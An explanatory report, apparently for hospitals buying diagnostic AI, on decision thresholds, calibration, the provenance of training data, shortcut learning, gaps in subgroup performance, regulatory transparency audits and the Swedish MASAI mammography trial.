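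At a threshold of 6%, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%, compared with 76% and 90% at a threshold of 50%. Among 1,000 women of whom 410 have cancer, as in that dataset, the higher threshold would miss about 90 more cancers and avoid about 170 false alarms. Under the harms that Wynants and colleagues assumed, the additional missed cancers would do more harm than avoiding the false alarms would prevent. A health system with long surgical waiting lists might give more weight to false alarms, since unnecessary operations delay necessary ones.

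People often set thresholds by a statistical rule. Dutta and colleagues chose a threshold of 9 for Sepsis-3 with the Youden index, which maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity and so gives a percentage point of each the same weight. In their data, one point of sensitivity corresponded to about 58 patients with sepsis, and one point of specificity to about 1,927 patients without it. The index therefore gave one missed case the same weight as 33 false alarms. If half the patients had had sepsis, a missed case and a false alarm would have had equal weight. Klontzas and colleagues advise against using the index uncritically, because weighting sensitivity and specificity equally rarely makes clinical sense.

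Another way to set the threshold is to match human readers. For Lunit's breast product, Insight MMG, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had chosen to match the specificity of the average screening radiologist. A threshold chosen this way reflects the balance those radiologists struck between missed cancers and false alarms, which may not suit another country's screening program.

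The same problem arises in official guidelines. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticizes research that aligns new risk models with a national 3% referral threshold. Under the rule above, a 3% threshold implies that a miss is about 32 times as harmful as a false alarm, whichever cancer the doctor suspects. But the harm from a delay, the risk of the investigations and the number of patients a clinic can see all vary between cancers.

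### Why the threshold rule needs calibrated probabilities

The rule compares p* with a probability, so it works only if the product's score is also a probability. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a maker halved every predicted risk, the order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But a patient with a true risk of 8% would get a prediction of 4%, and a product with a threshold of 5% would no longer flag the patient.

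*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models for the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUROCs in two million patients were almost the same, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated and put 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above the 20% treatment threshold. NICE Framingham overestimated risk and put 206 above it, so using it would have led to far more unnecessary treatment despite its slightly better AUROC.

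Epic's sepsis score isn't a probability. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and the positive predictive value was no higher than 50% at any threshold. To flag patients with at least a 5% risk, a hospital would have to find the score at which about 5% of its own patients with that score turn out to have sepsis, rather than set the threshold to 5.

A model that is well calibrated in one hospital may be poorly calibrated in another, for example because prevalence differs or because laboratories measure the inputs differently. The direction of the error can be hard to predict. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, developed on patients of whom 31% had the condition. It overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, although the higher prevalence there (44%) would suggest an underestimate. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck data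 improved its predictions.

A hospital can check calibration by first comparing the average predicted risk with the share of patients who turn out to have the disease, then doing the same for patients at different levels of predicted risk. For a precise curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital would need about 10,000 patients to meet that minimum. Buyers may find little published evidence to use instead, because studies of machine learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

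### Someone can act on the flag in time

A correct flag is of little use if clinicians have already acted. The median warning time for Sepsis-3 was 3.4 hours, but in a quarter of cases it was less than an hour. These times were also measured to the first culture or antibiotic, when a clinician presumably already suspected an infection.

Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early may come from clinicians' own suspicions. Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they are worried about sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But the mix of patients probably changed too, because another measure, which tends to rise with prevalence, went up. The AUROC also didn't fall when they used only scores from before the orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.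 These results are therefore suggestive evidence, at best, that the model depends on clinicians' suspicions.

Staff also need time to respond. At the threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 21.2% of encounters, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals, of which about 29 were sepsis. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 42 hours of staff time a day. Raising the threshold to 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department increased the PPV to 19.5%, but the model would still have flagged more than a third of these patients and caught only 69% of the sepsis cases.

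In the London screening study, Google's system typically finished its reading 17.7 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading came about two days later. That speed helps only if the service can use the result. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed relied on paper to organize their work, and the national screening software couldn't receive the system's results automatically.

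A product can also shift work to people who have less time for it. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second human reader with Google's system would cut ordinary readings by 46% but increase arbitration, in which experts settle disputed cases, by 60%. In some services radiographers may do the ordinary readings but not the arbitration. A service short of arbitrators could have a longer queue even though its total reading time falls.

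### What makers state, and what a hospital can test

Besides the intended use, makers often state which scanners are compatible and which cases the product can't handle. Google's system, for example, excludes women with breast implants, exams with missing or additional views, and images below a certain size. A hospital can check these conditions against its own archive before buying.

The other assumptions are harder to find. Youssef and colleagues found that many makers don't publish how they defined the disease. Epic lets its customers, but not the public, see the full details of how it developed its sepsis model. Makers often don't state the ratio of harms or the time available for a response. Klontzas and colleagues note that makers often expect buyers to work out how a product will perform at the local prevalence of the disease.

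| Assumption | Do makers state it? | What a hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Sometimes | Compare the flags with its own definition, or have clinicians review a sample of charts |
| Prevalence | Often only for the test | Count its own cases and recalculate the PPV |
| Inputs | Scanners often, charting habits rarely | Compare flag rates between scanners or wards, and before and after upgrades |
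| Harms | Rarely | Choose its own ratio and see which threshold fits |
| Time to act | Rarely | Run the product silently and compare the times of flags and treatment |

The check on inputs is one of the easiest because it doesn't require knowing who was ill. Kelly's team noticed the problem in London after about two weeks from recall rates alone.

The ratio of harms is a judgment that no test can show to be right, but clinicians can see its consequences before they make it. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a program that shows the clinical team the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and lets the team choose one. A hospital can do this with a purchased product only if the maker lets its staff change the threshold. Transpara 1.5 let users set the score above which it marked a finding, with a default of 60. Klontzas and colleagues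 warn that other products with a CE mark don't always allow this.

Small hospitals will find calibration the hardest to check. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months. At that rate, they would need almost a year of combined data to reach 200 cases.

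## Why does it matter where the training data came from?

A maker can train a product only on the cases it can get. Data provenance is the account of which hospitals, patients, machines and years those cases came from, how the maker selected them, and under what permission it uses them. The same questions apply to the cases a maker uses to test the product and set its threshold.

### How makers get data

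Some makers work with a hospital. Paige, which makes the prostate biopsy product mentioned earlier, had almost 7 million digitized slides when Tempus (2025), a precision medicine company, announced it was buying the company. Tempus credits the collection to Paige's relationship with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and says the data come from 45 countries. It doesn't say how many slides came from each country, so a hospital in Brazil can't tell how many, if any, came from Brazilian patients.

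Other makers buy data. According to Asia Business Daily's *Volpara Acquisition by New Zealand Multinational Completed*, Lunit, the Korean maker of Insight MMG, used to pay individual hospitals high prices for images and built its breast product with 300,000 of them. In May 2024 it bought Volpara, a breast-imaging software company that held 117 million mammography images and could add about 20 million a year from its customers. Lunit's finance chief had valued each image at 3,000 to 4,000 won, or about $2 to $3 (Asia Business Daily's *Lunit Secures US Foothold by Acquiring AI Company Volpara*). That would make the archive worth more than Lunit paid for the whole company, though he was defending the purchase and had reason to value it highly. The hospitals and clinics that use Volpara's software consent to this data collection, but neither article mentions whether anyone asked the patients.

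Makers can also use public datasets, such as the 112,120 chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Outsiders can inspect these images, but *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) notes that a dataset may restrict who can use it and for what. Open data are uncommon even in published research. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) found that only 16% of 390 clinical AI studies used them.

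One Australian case is unusually well documented because the privacy regulator, the OAIC, looked into it. I-MED, the country's largest imaging network, gave patient data to Annalise.ai, then its joint venture with Harrison.ai. The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* puts the total at fewer than 30 million imaging studies between April 2020 and January 2022, with a similar number of reports. I-MED neither told the patients nor asked for their consent. It argued that it didn't have to, because the data were no longer personal information once it had removed the identifying details.

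I-MED had replaced names and patient numbers with codes, shifted dates at random, merged unusual values into larger categories and blanked out text on the images. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from identifying patients or passing the data on. A very small number of records still contained personal information when they reached Annalise.ai, which reported them to I-MED. In July 2025 the Privacy Commissioner closed the inquiries, satisfied that the remaining risk of identification was low enough. The Commissioner added that the report, which doesn't mention payment, was not an endorsement of I-MED's practices.

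*Unauthorised Use of Patient Information to Train Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a ministerial brief from Australia's device regulator, the TGA, written in November 2024, explains that device law contained no requirements on how makers source data. A product's authorization in Australia therefore did not show that patients had agreed to the use of their data.

De-identifying data by shifting dates and merging categories protects patients, but it makes it harder for a buyer to establish later which years and which small groups the data cover. The size of an archive also does not show how much of it a maker used. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports more than 800,000 training images for Annalise.ai's product, and the TGA brief notes that some of the data came from other sources.

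### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The hospital where an X-ray was taken can be a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC of three models on new patients.

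| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals looked excellent when tested on patients pooled from both, but within either hospital it was only about as good as a model trained there alone.

The pooled score is so high because the hospital predicts the label. If every patient with pneumonia is paired with every patient without it, then in about 73% of the pairs the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all these pairs right. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, so the rule ties them, which counts as half right. Adding half of that 25% to the 73% gives about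 86%. Zech's team tried such a rule, which ignores the X-ray, and it reached an AUROC of 0.861.

A model can apply this rule only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. A separate model did this correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, helped by details such as the markers that show which side is left.

The hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They drew equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The model did better on pooled patients when the rates were 9% and 1% than when both were 5%, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are imprecise.

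Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers created a more extreme version of this problem by training detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites and the other images from the NIH. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. When the team pasted in a side marker typical of the COVID-19 images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

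Simpler models did no better. Taking infected and uninfected patients from the same Spanish region did not help either, because the images still came from different collections. DeGrave and colleagues also point out a limit of external validation. If more men than women are infected in both the training hospitals and the test hospital, a model that recognizes sex can score well in both places without detecting the disease.

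These were research models, and a product's maker may have been more careful, but newer models can also be affected. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add one abnormality to normal X-rays. Every diagnostic model tested, including two foundation models, also changed its scores for other conditions. Some of that may be reasonable, because lung conditions often occur together, and the generator may have altered more than intended. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites tests on four public datasets in which no model design consistently performed well when the hospital changed. The data mattered more than the design, so a buyer will probably learn more by asking about the data.

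### Patients who are rare or absent

Training reduces the average error, and patients who are rare in the training data contribute little to that average. Suppose 2% of the training images show dark skin, and a model gets 30% of those wrong and 10% of the others. Bringing the error on dark skin down to 10% would lower the average error by 0.4 percentage points. Reducing the error on all other images from 10% to 9.5% would lower it by 0.49 points, so it would count as the larger improvement in training.

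Dermatology models tend to do worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* cites an evaluation that found this gap using a diverse set of images with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Too few training images is a plausible cause, but labels, camera settings and thresholds can also produce a gap like this.

Readers of studies of AI in cancer care usually can't check who was in the data. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (D'Amiano, Cheunkarndee et al., 2025) reviewed 118 studies published from 2016 to 2021. Six reported patients' race, and 88% of the patients in those six were White.

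A threshold can also be distorted if groups are missing from the data used to set it. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems with thresholds set only on women aged 40 to 49. When applied to women of all screening ages, these thresholds increased cancer detection by 19% to 36%, but they more than doubled the false-positive rate for every system, with increases of 130% to 232%.

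### Strong averages that hide a weak subgroup

A chest drain is a tube that treats a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray reliably indicates that somebody has already made the diagnosis. *There is no free benchmark* describes a model with an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, but only 0.77 in patients without a drain, for whom an alert would be useful. To discover the problem, the developers would have had to record which X-rays showed a drain, which datasets don't normally label.

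A diagnostic model can perform worse on a subgroup that isn't defined by demographics. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography model missed more abnormalities when the sign was architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue. Misses were not significantly associated with race or breast density, so a maker that broke them down only by race would not have found the problem.

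Sometimes two patient characteristics matter together. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined a mammography product in women who had had breast surgery or had a clip from an earlier biopsy. Based on the paper's counts, among women with a clip and no cancer, the product gave an elevated score to 6.1% of White women and 9.8% of the others. The falsely flagged women were also older, so race may not be the cause. But a hospital with few White patients could still have a false alarm rate among women with clips that is higher than the 7.4% average.

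### Race, sex and the move to another hospital

Models can infer race, sex and age from medical images far better than radiologists can. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether models trained only to detect disease pick up this information too. The team took trained chest X-ray models and retrained only the final step to predict the patient's demographic group. The retrained models predicted it well, so the disease models must have retained the information. The team found the same in models for skin and eye images.

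A model can contain demographic information without using it. But the models that encoded demographics more strongly also tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. The rate of missed disease differed by as much as 30 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. The correlation is consistent with models using age or race as a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that they do.

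Makers can reduce these differences. Yang and colleagues found several training methods that narrowed them with little loss of AUROC, and *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images improved fairness and made race harder to detect. However, for models that sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal, smaller differences in error rates came with larger differences in calibration between groups.

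The improvement in fairness is also often lost when a model is used on data from elsewhere. For 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic, Yang's team checked whether the models that were fairest on the original data were also fairest on data from elsewhere. In five combinations, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. Overall AUROC carried over much more reliably.

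One model trained at Stanford classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate when tested there. On X-rays from Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. A hospital that relied on the Stanford result would not have expected this gap between men and women.

On average, the models that encoded the least demographic information stayed fairer on data from new sources than models chosen for having the smallest fairness gap on data from their training source. A maker could use this finding to choose between candidate models, but a hospital usually can't check how much demographic information a product encodes. The evidence on race is narrower than the rest, since only two of the six X-ray datasets recorded it, both from the United States. Removing all trace of a characteristic isn't always desirable, because some characteristics cause real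 differences in risk, as sex does for breast cancer.

### Does more diverse data solve the problem?

Training on data from several hospitals helps when a model has seen too few cases of some kind. In Zech's study, the model trained on two hospitals had a higher AUROC in Indiana than either single-hospital model, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap and it also had more training data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies, and all six found lower performance at outside sites. One model with good training data from several centers fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% in accuracy. Another model's specificity dropped from 94% to 70% when researchers tested it on older trauma patients. Six studies are too few to show how much of that difference the training data explain.

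Developers may be unable to collect enough real cases of a rare disease. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added synthetic images of underrepresented groups and conditions to the training data, which made the classifiers fairer when they were used on data that differed from the training data.

But adding a second hospital can also create a shortcut, as happened when Zech's team pooled data from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. More data of the same kind won't remove the shortcut. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that large datasets can preserve such patterns and that higher-capacity models may exploit them more efficiently. A maker can guard against this by balancing disease rates between sources and reporting results within each hospital.

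More diverse training data doesn't correct bad measurements or labels either. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, overestimate it in people with darker skin, as Alderman and colleagues note. Adding more of these patients to a risk score's training data adds more readings that are too high. The score that used medical spending as a stand-in for health needs would still have had its flaw with twice as many Black patients in its data.

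The most important limit for a buyer is that a description of the training data doesn't show how well the product works for a given group. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on one dataset from Boston. In the standard models for detecting an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Other models closed the gap with a similar AUROC. The same description of the training data would fit all of these models, and only results by age group would show which ones had the gap. Makers often leave such results out. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the Japanese products it examined came with results by age, sex or ethnicity.

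Subgroup results are useful only if they are reported with the number of ill patients in each subgroup. If a product finds 18 of 20 cancers in a group, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. A buyer also needs to know where the data came from, because they can't tell from results by sex or age whether the ill and the well patients came from different hospitals.

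### The STANDING Together recommendations

The international STANDING Together project set out what the documentation of a health dataset should contain. Between 2021 and 2023, more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, clinicians, data scientists and regulators. Participants voted on draft items in three online rounds, and 26 people then settled the wording at a two-day meeting, where an item needed 70% of the votes to stay in. Alderman and colleagues present the resulting 29 recommendations.

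Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who compile datasets. Compilers should describe where the data came from, how they selected cases, what changed over time, and who assigned the labels. They should also name the groups that are missing and give the share of patients whose details are recorded as "unknown" or "other". They should document the permission for using the data, including what patients were told and whether they consented. For the I-MED data, the documentation would have to state that patients weren't informed.

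The other 11 are for those who use the data, including makers. A maker should decide in advance which groups might be at risk of worse performance, report results for each with a measure of uncertainty, and then check for worse performance in groups it hadn't expected. It should also disclose any method it used to change performance between groups, such as separate thresholds. These 11 go well beyond provenance and would address the problem of 3,456 models with the same description.

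The recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator or funder requires them. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) reports that the British and Australian device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council have acknowledged them, but that adoption needs more work. Laws, who helped develop the recommendations, and Cockburn concede that following them in full may be expensive and that supporting tools are lacking.

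Makers may object that details of their data are commercially sensitive. Alderman and colleagues accept that a maker may be unable to share its data, but consider a descriptive summary valuable even then. Some makers won't have all the answers because they received incomplete documentation with a dataset. Under the recommendations, these makers should state what is missing and explain why.

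## What can a hospital learn from public documents and published studies?

Before buying a product, a hospital can read the regulator's summary, the maker's website, the instructions for use and any journal articles. Several research teams have surveyed these sources for large groups of products. A buyer can usually learn what a product is for, and often how accurate it was in a test. It is much harder to find out whose scans the maker used to train it, or how well it works for particular groups of patients.

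### What makers publish

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) audits 14 radiology products sold in Europe, all in a medium-to-high risk class. In January 2023 the researchers searched the makers' websites, journal articles and two public databases for answers to 55 questions about each product. They gave one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. The median product scored 29.1% of the possible points. Vara, for breast screening, scored highest at 60.9%, and SenseCare Lung Pro lowest at 6.4%.

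| What the researchers looked for | Products with an answer (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Full statement of the intended use | 11 |
| Published test of accuracy | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| When the training data were collected | 3 |
| How the training cases were labelled | 3 |
| How the maker monitors bias or data quality | 0 |

Some makers published warnings that are useful to hospitals deciding whether to buy. ScreenPoint Medical, for example, stated that Western populations were overrepresented in Transpara's training data, and that this might explain the product's lower performance in an Asian setting.

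One person did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each maker's website. The team also ignored paywalled articles and articles without a co-author from the company, so an independent study earned a product no points. The researchers argue that few people would spend hours looking, but a hospital about to sign a contract would surely spend longer than ten minutes, so it could probably find more than these scores suggest.

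US summaries have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized up to July 2023. The summaries for 660 devices (95.5%) didn't describe the study patients' demographics, and those for 631 (91.3%) had no results by sex, age, race or any other subgroup. Makers reported sensitivity for only 166 devices and PPV for 43.

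Some of these omissions are reasonable, because the FDA's list includes scanners and image-processing software for which sensitivity may not be a meaningful measure. Youssef and colleagues sorted 298 radiology devices from the list and found that 200 were for managing or processing images. The mix of devices doesn't explain the missing demographics, since makers test image-processing software on patients' images too. Reporting of subgroup results has improved, from 2.5% of older devices to 19.3% of those authorized since 2021.

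Japanese law requires makers to put essential safety and performance information in a package insert. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers the inserts of 20 products. None gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in the maker's standalone test, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

The inserts are still worth reading for their accuracy figures. One maker of breast ultrasound software reported a sensitivity of 100% per patient and a specificity of 2.2%, so the software marked something in nearly every patient without a lesion. Another maker based its sensitivity figure for lung nodules on 36 cases.

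### What an average can hide

Journal articles often describe the patients better than regulatory documents do, but few report results separately for different patient groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave a breakdown of their patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77, covering 52 products, also reported results by at least one of these characteristics. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report such results, and sponsorship by the maker made no clear difference.

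A short calculation shows how much an overall figure can conceal. Suppose a product finds 84 of 100 ill patients, and 47 of the 100 are women. If all 16 missed patients are women, the product found 31 of 47 women, a sensitivity of 66%, and every man. The general formula for the lowest possible sensitivity in a subgroup is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x,

where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the ill patients. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Walston and colleagues used the subgroup's share of all patients for x, which gives the right answer only if the disease is as common in the subgroup as in everyone else.

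Asian patients made up a median of 14% of patients in the datasets that reported them. If 14 of the 100 patients were Asian, the product could have missed all 14 and still reached 84%. Real results are very unlikely to be that uneven, but a hospital can't rule it out from the published average.

Reliable subgroup results need large studies. Walston and colleagues estimated that a test of tuberculosis-detection software would need about 1,400 patients of each sex if 10% had the disease and the target sensitivity was 90%. They judged 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets too small to compare men and women.

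### The August 2026 audit and its denominator

The headline figure from the largest of these audits is misleadingly favorable. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline. It reports that nearly a quarter of the summaries (128 of 519) had no evidence for any of the six.

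The 519 summaries exclude 586 that the team dropped because they contained no relevant evidence. Those 586 should be counted with the 128, which brings the summaries without relevant evidence to 714 of 1,105, or 65%. Including them also cuts the share of summaries with evidence for each principle by more than half.

| Principle | Example of evidence that counted | Summaries | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
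|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, handling of missing data | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results by subgroup | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Origin of the data and model | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighted image regions | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

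The figure of 714 summaries with no evidence for any principle may be somewhat too high. The researchers first searched for 19 words such as "fairness", "bias" and "repeatability". The list didn't include "subgroup" or "sex", so the search alone could miss a summary with results for men and women. They also checked summaries without any of these words by hand, which should have caught many such cases. Even if they missed a hundred, more than half of the summaries would still have had no evidence.

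### Missing from public view, or missing altogether?

If a public document leaves out a test, the maker may still have done it and the regulator may still have seen the results. Salih and colleagues say this about their own findings, since they had no access to confidential submissions. In Europe, buyers see even less of what regulators see, because the clinical evidence that makers supply for a CE mark isn't public.

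A small study suggests that makers know much more than they publish, and that a hospital can learn more by asking them than by searching public documents. For *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) sent three companies a long questionnaire and followed up with a call. The companies gave enough information to score between 59% and 67%. The audit of 14 European products applied an adapted version of this questionnaire to public documents and found a median score of 29.1%. The comparison is rough, because the three companies volunteered and only one of their tools was already on sale.

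### How many products have published studies

The number of products with published studies has grown quickly in Europe. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2025) looked for journal articles about 173 radiology products that had a CE mark in March 2023. They found at least one for 66% of the products, compared with 36% of 100 products in a 2020 review that used the same method. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with an article rose from 39% to 81%, so published evidence tends to accumulate as products age.

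The quality of the evidence improved less. Antonissen and colleagues sorted studies into six levels, from technical feasibility (level 1) and accuracy (level 2) to effects on patients (level 5) and on society, such as cost-effectiveness (level 6). The share of products with any study at levels 3 to 6 rose from 18% to 31%. But level 3 includes reader studies on old scans, so a product can reach it without having affected any patient's care. Of the newer studies, 45% were independent of the maker and only 16% were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data.

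The evidence in the US looks far worse. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the count cited at the start. The team, which includes Lunde, linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial, 12 to a published one, and only 3 to a trial of patient outcomes.

Much of the contrast with Europe comes from how the teams searched and what they counted.

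| Study | Products | Where the team looked | Share with a published study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 in Europe, radiology only | PubMed, a product register, makers' websites | 66% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 in the US | Two article databases, by product, maker or institution | 39% |
| Youssef and colleagues | 98 in the US, radiology only | Makers' product pages | 13% |
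| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 in the US | Trial numbers on FDA summary pages, then linked articles | 0.9% |

The last row counts only articles that the team could trace from a trial number on an FDA page. A trial that started after the product was cleared would normally have no number there. The team also ran an automated search for device names alongside words such as "mortality", which an ordinary accuracy study may not contain. The team linked only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial, which seems too low to be a count of all existing trials. An earlier US count that used a different method found 22 devices tested in randomized trials, according to MedTech Dive.

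So 0.9% is a poor estimate of the share of US devices with published studies. The finding that very few have evidence on patient outcomes is better supported. Lin and colleagues searched FDA summaries for such evidence in a different way and also found it for only 3 of 691 devices. The true number is probably higher than 3, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

### What strong evidence looks like: the Swedish mammography trial

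MASAI, the best-known trial of a diagnostic AI product, tested Transpara in Sweden's public breast-screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's results on interval cancers.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam. In the other group, Transpara scored each exam first, then one radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score. These radiologists had the software's findings to help them, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

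An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a screening that didn't detect it and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Gommers and colleagues explain that earlier research had shown that screening with AI found more cancers and reduced radiologists' work, but its effect on interval cancers was unknown. Counting interval cancers requires following women for years, so makers can't do it in a quick test on old scans unless someone has already recorded what happened to the patients.

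The table combines the detection rates from the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the interval cancer rates from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the accuracy figures from epocrates.

| | With Transpara | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
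| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that reading with AI was no worse than reading by two radiologists on the interval cancer rate.

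This trial is much stronger evidence than a maker's own accuracy test. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, and the radiologists were making real decisions about patients. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers had planned three analyses in advance, including a safety check on the first 80,033 women. Gommers and colleagues list a cancer charity, Sweden's regional cancer centers and the government as funders, but no companies.

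The trial doesn't yet show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, and only longer follow-up can settle that. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, because interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is why the European expert panel sees a real benefit.

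The result may also apply only partly to a hospital elsewhere. A clinic where a single radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to eliminate, so it shouldn't expect the same cut in workload. The trial tested Transpara together with a particular way of dividing the work, so it can't show what would happen if a clinic turned on the software's marks without changing how it divides the work.

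### How a product can be cleared with little new evidence

MASAI tested Transpara, and its results aren't evidence for a competing product just because that product is "substantially equivalent" in the FDA's sense. Products linked by equivalence can do quite different jobs.

Youssef and colleagues traced the 98 products in their study back through their predicates. Transpara was cleared as equivalent to OsteoDetect, a product for detecting broken bones, and became the most common predicate for products that detect breast lesions. In another chain, the maker of EchoGo Pro, a product for detecting coronary artery disease on ultrasound, claimed equivalence to a product that detects breast lesions. Youssef and colleagues accept that such claims may meet the FDA's definition of equivalence, but argue that the products are far from equivalent as diagnostic tools.

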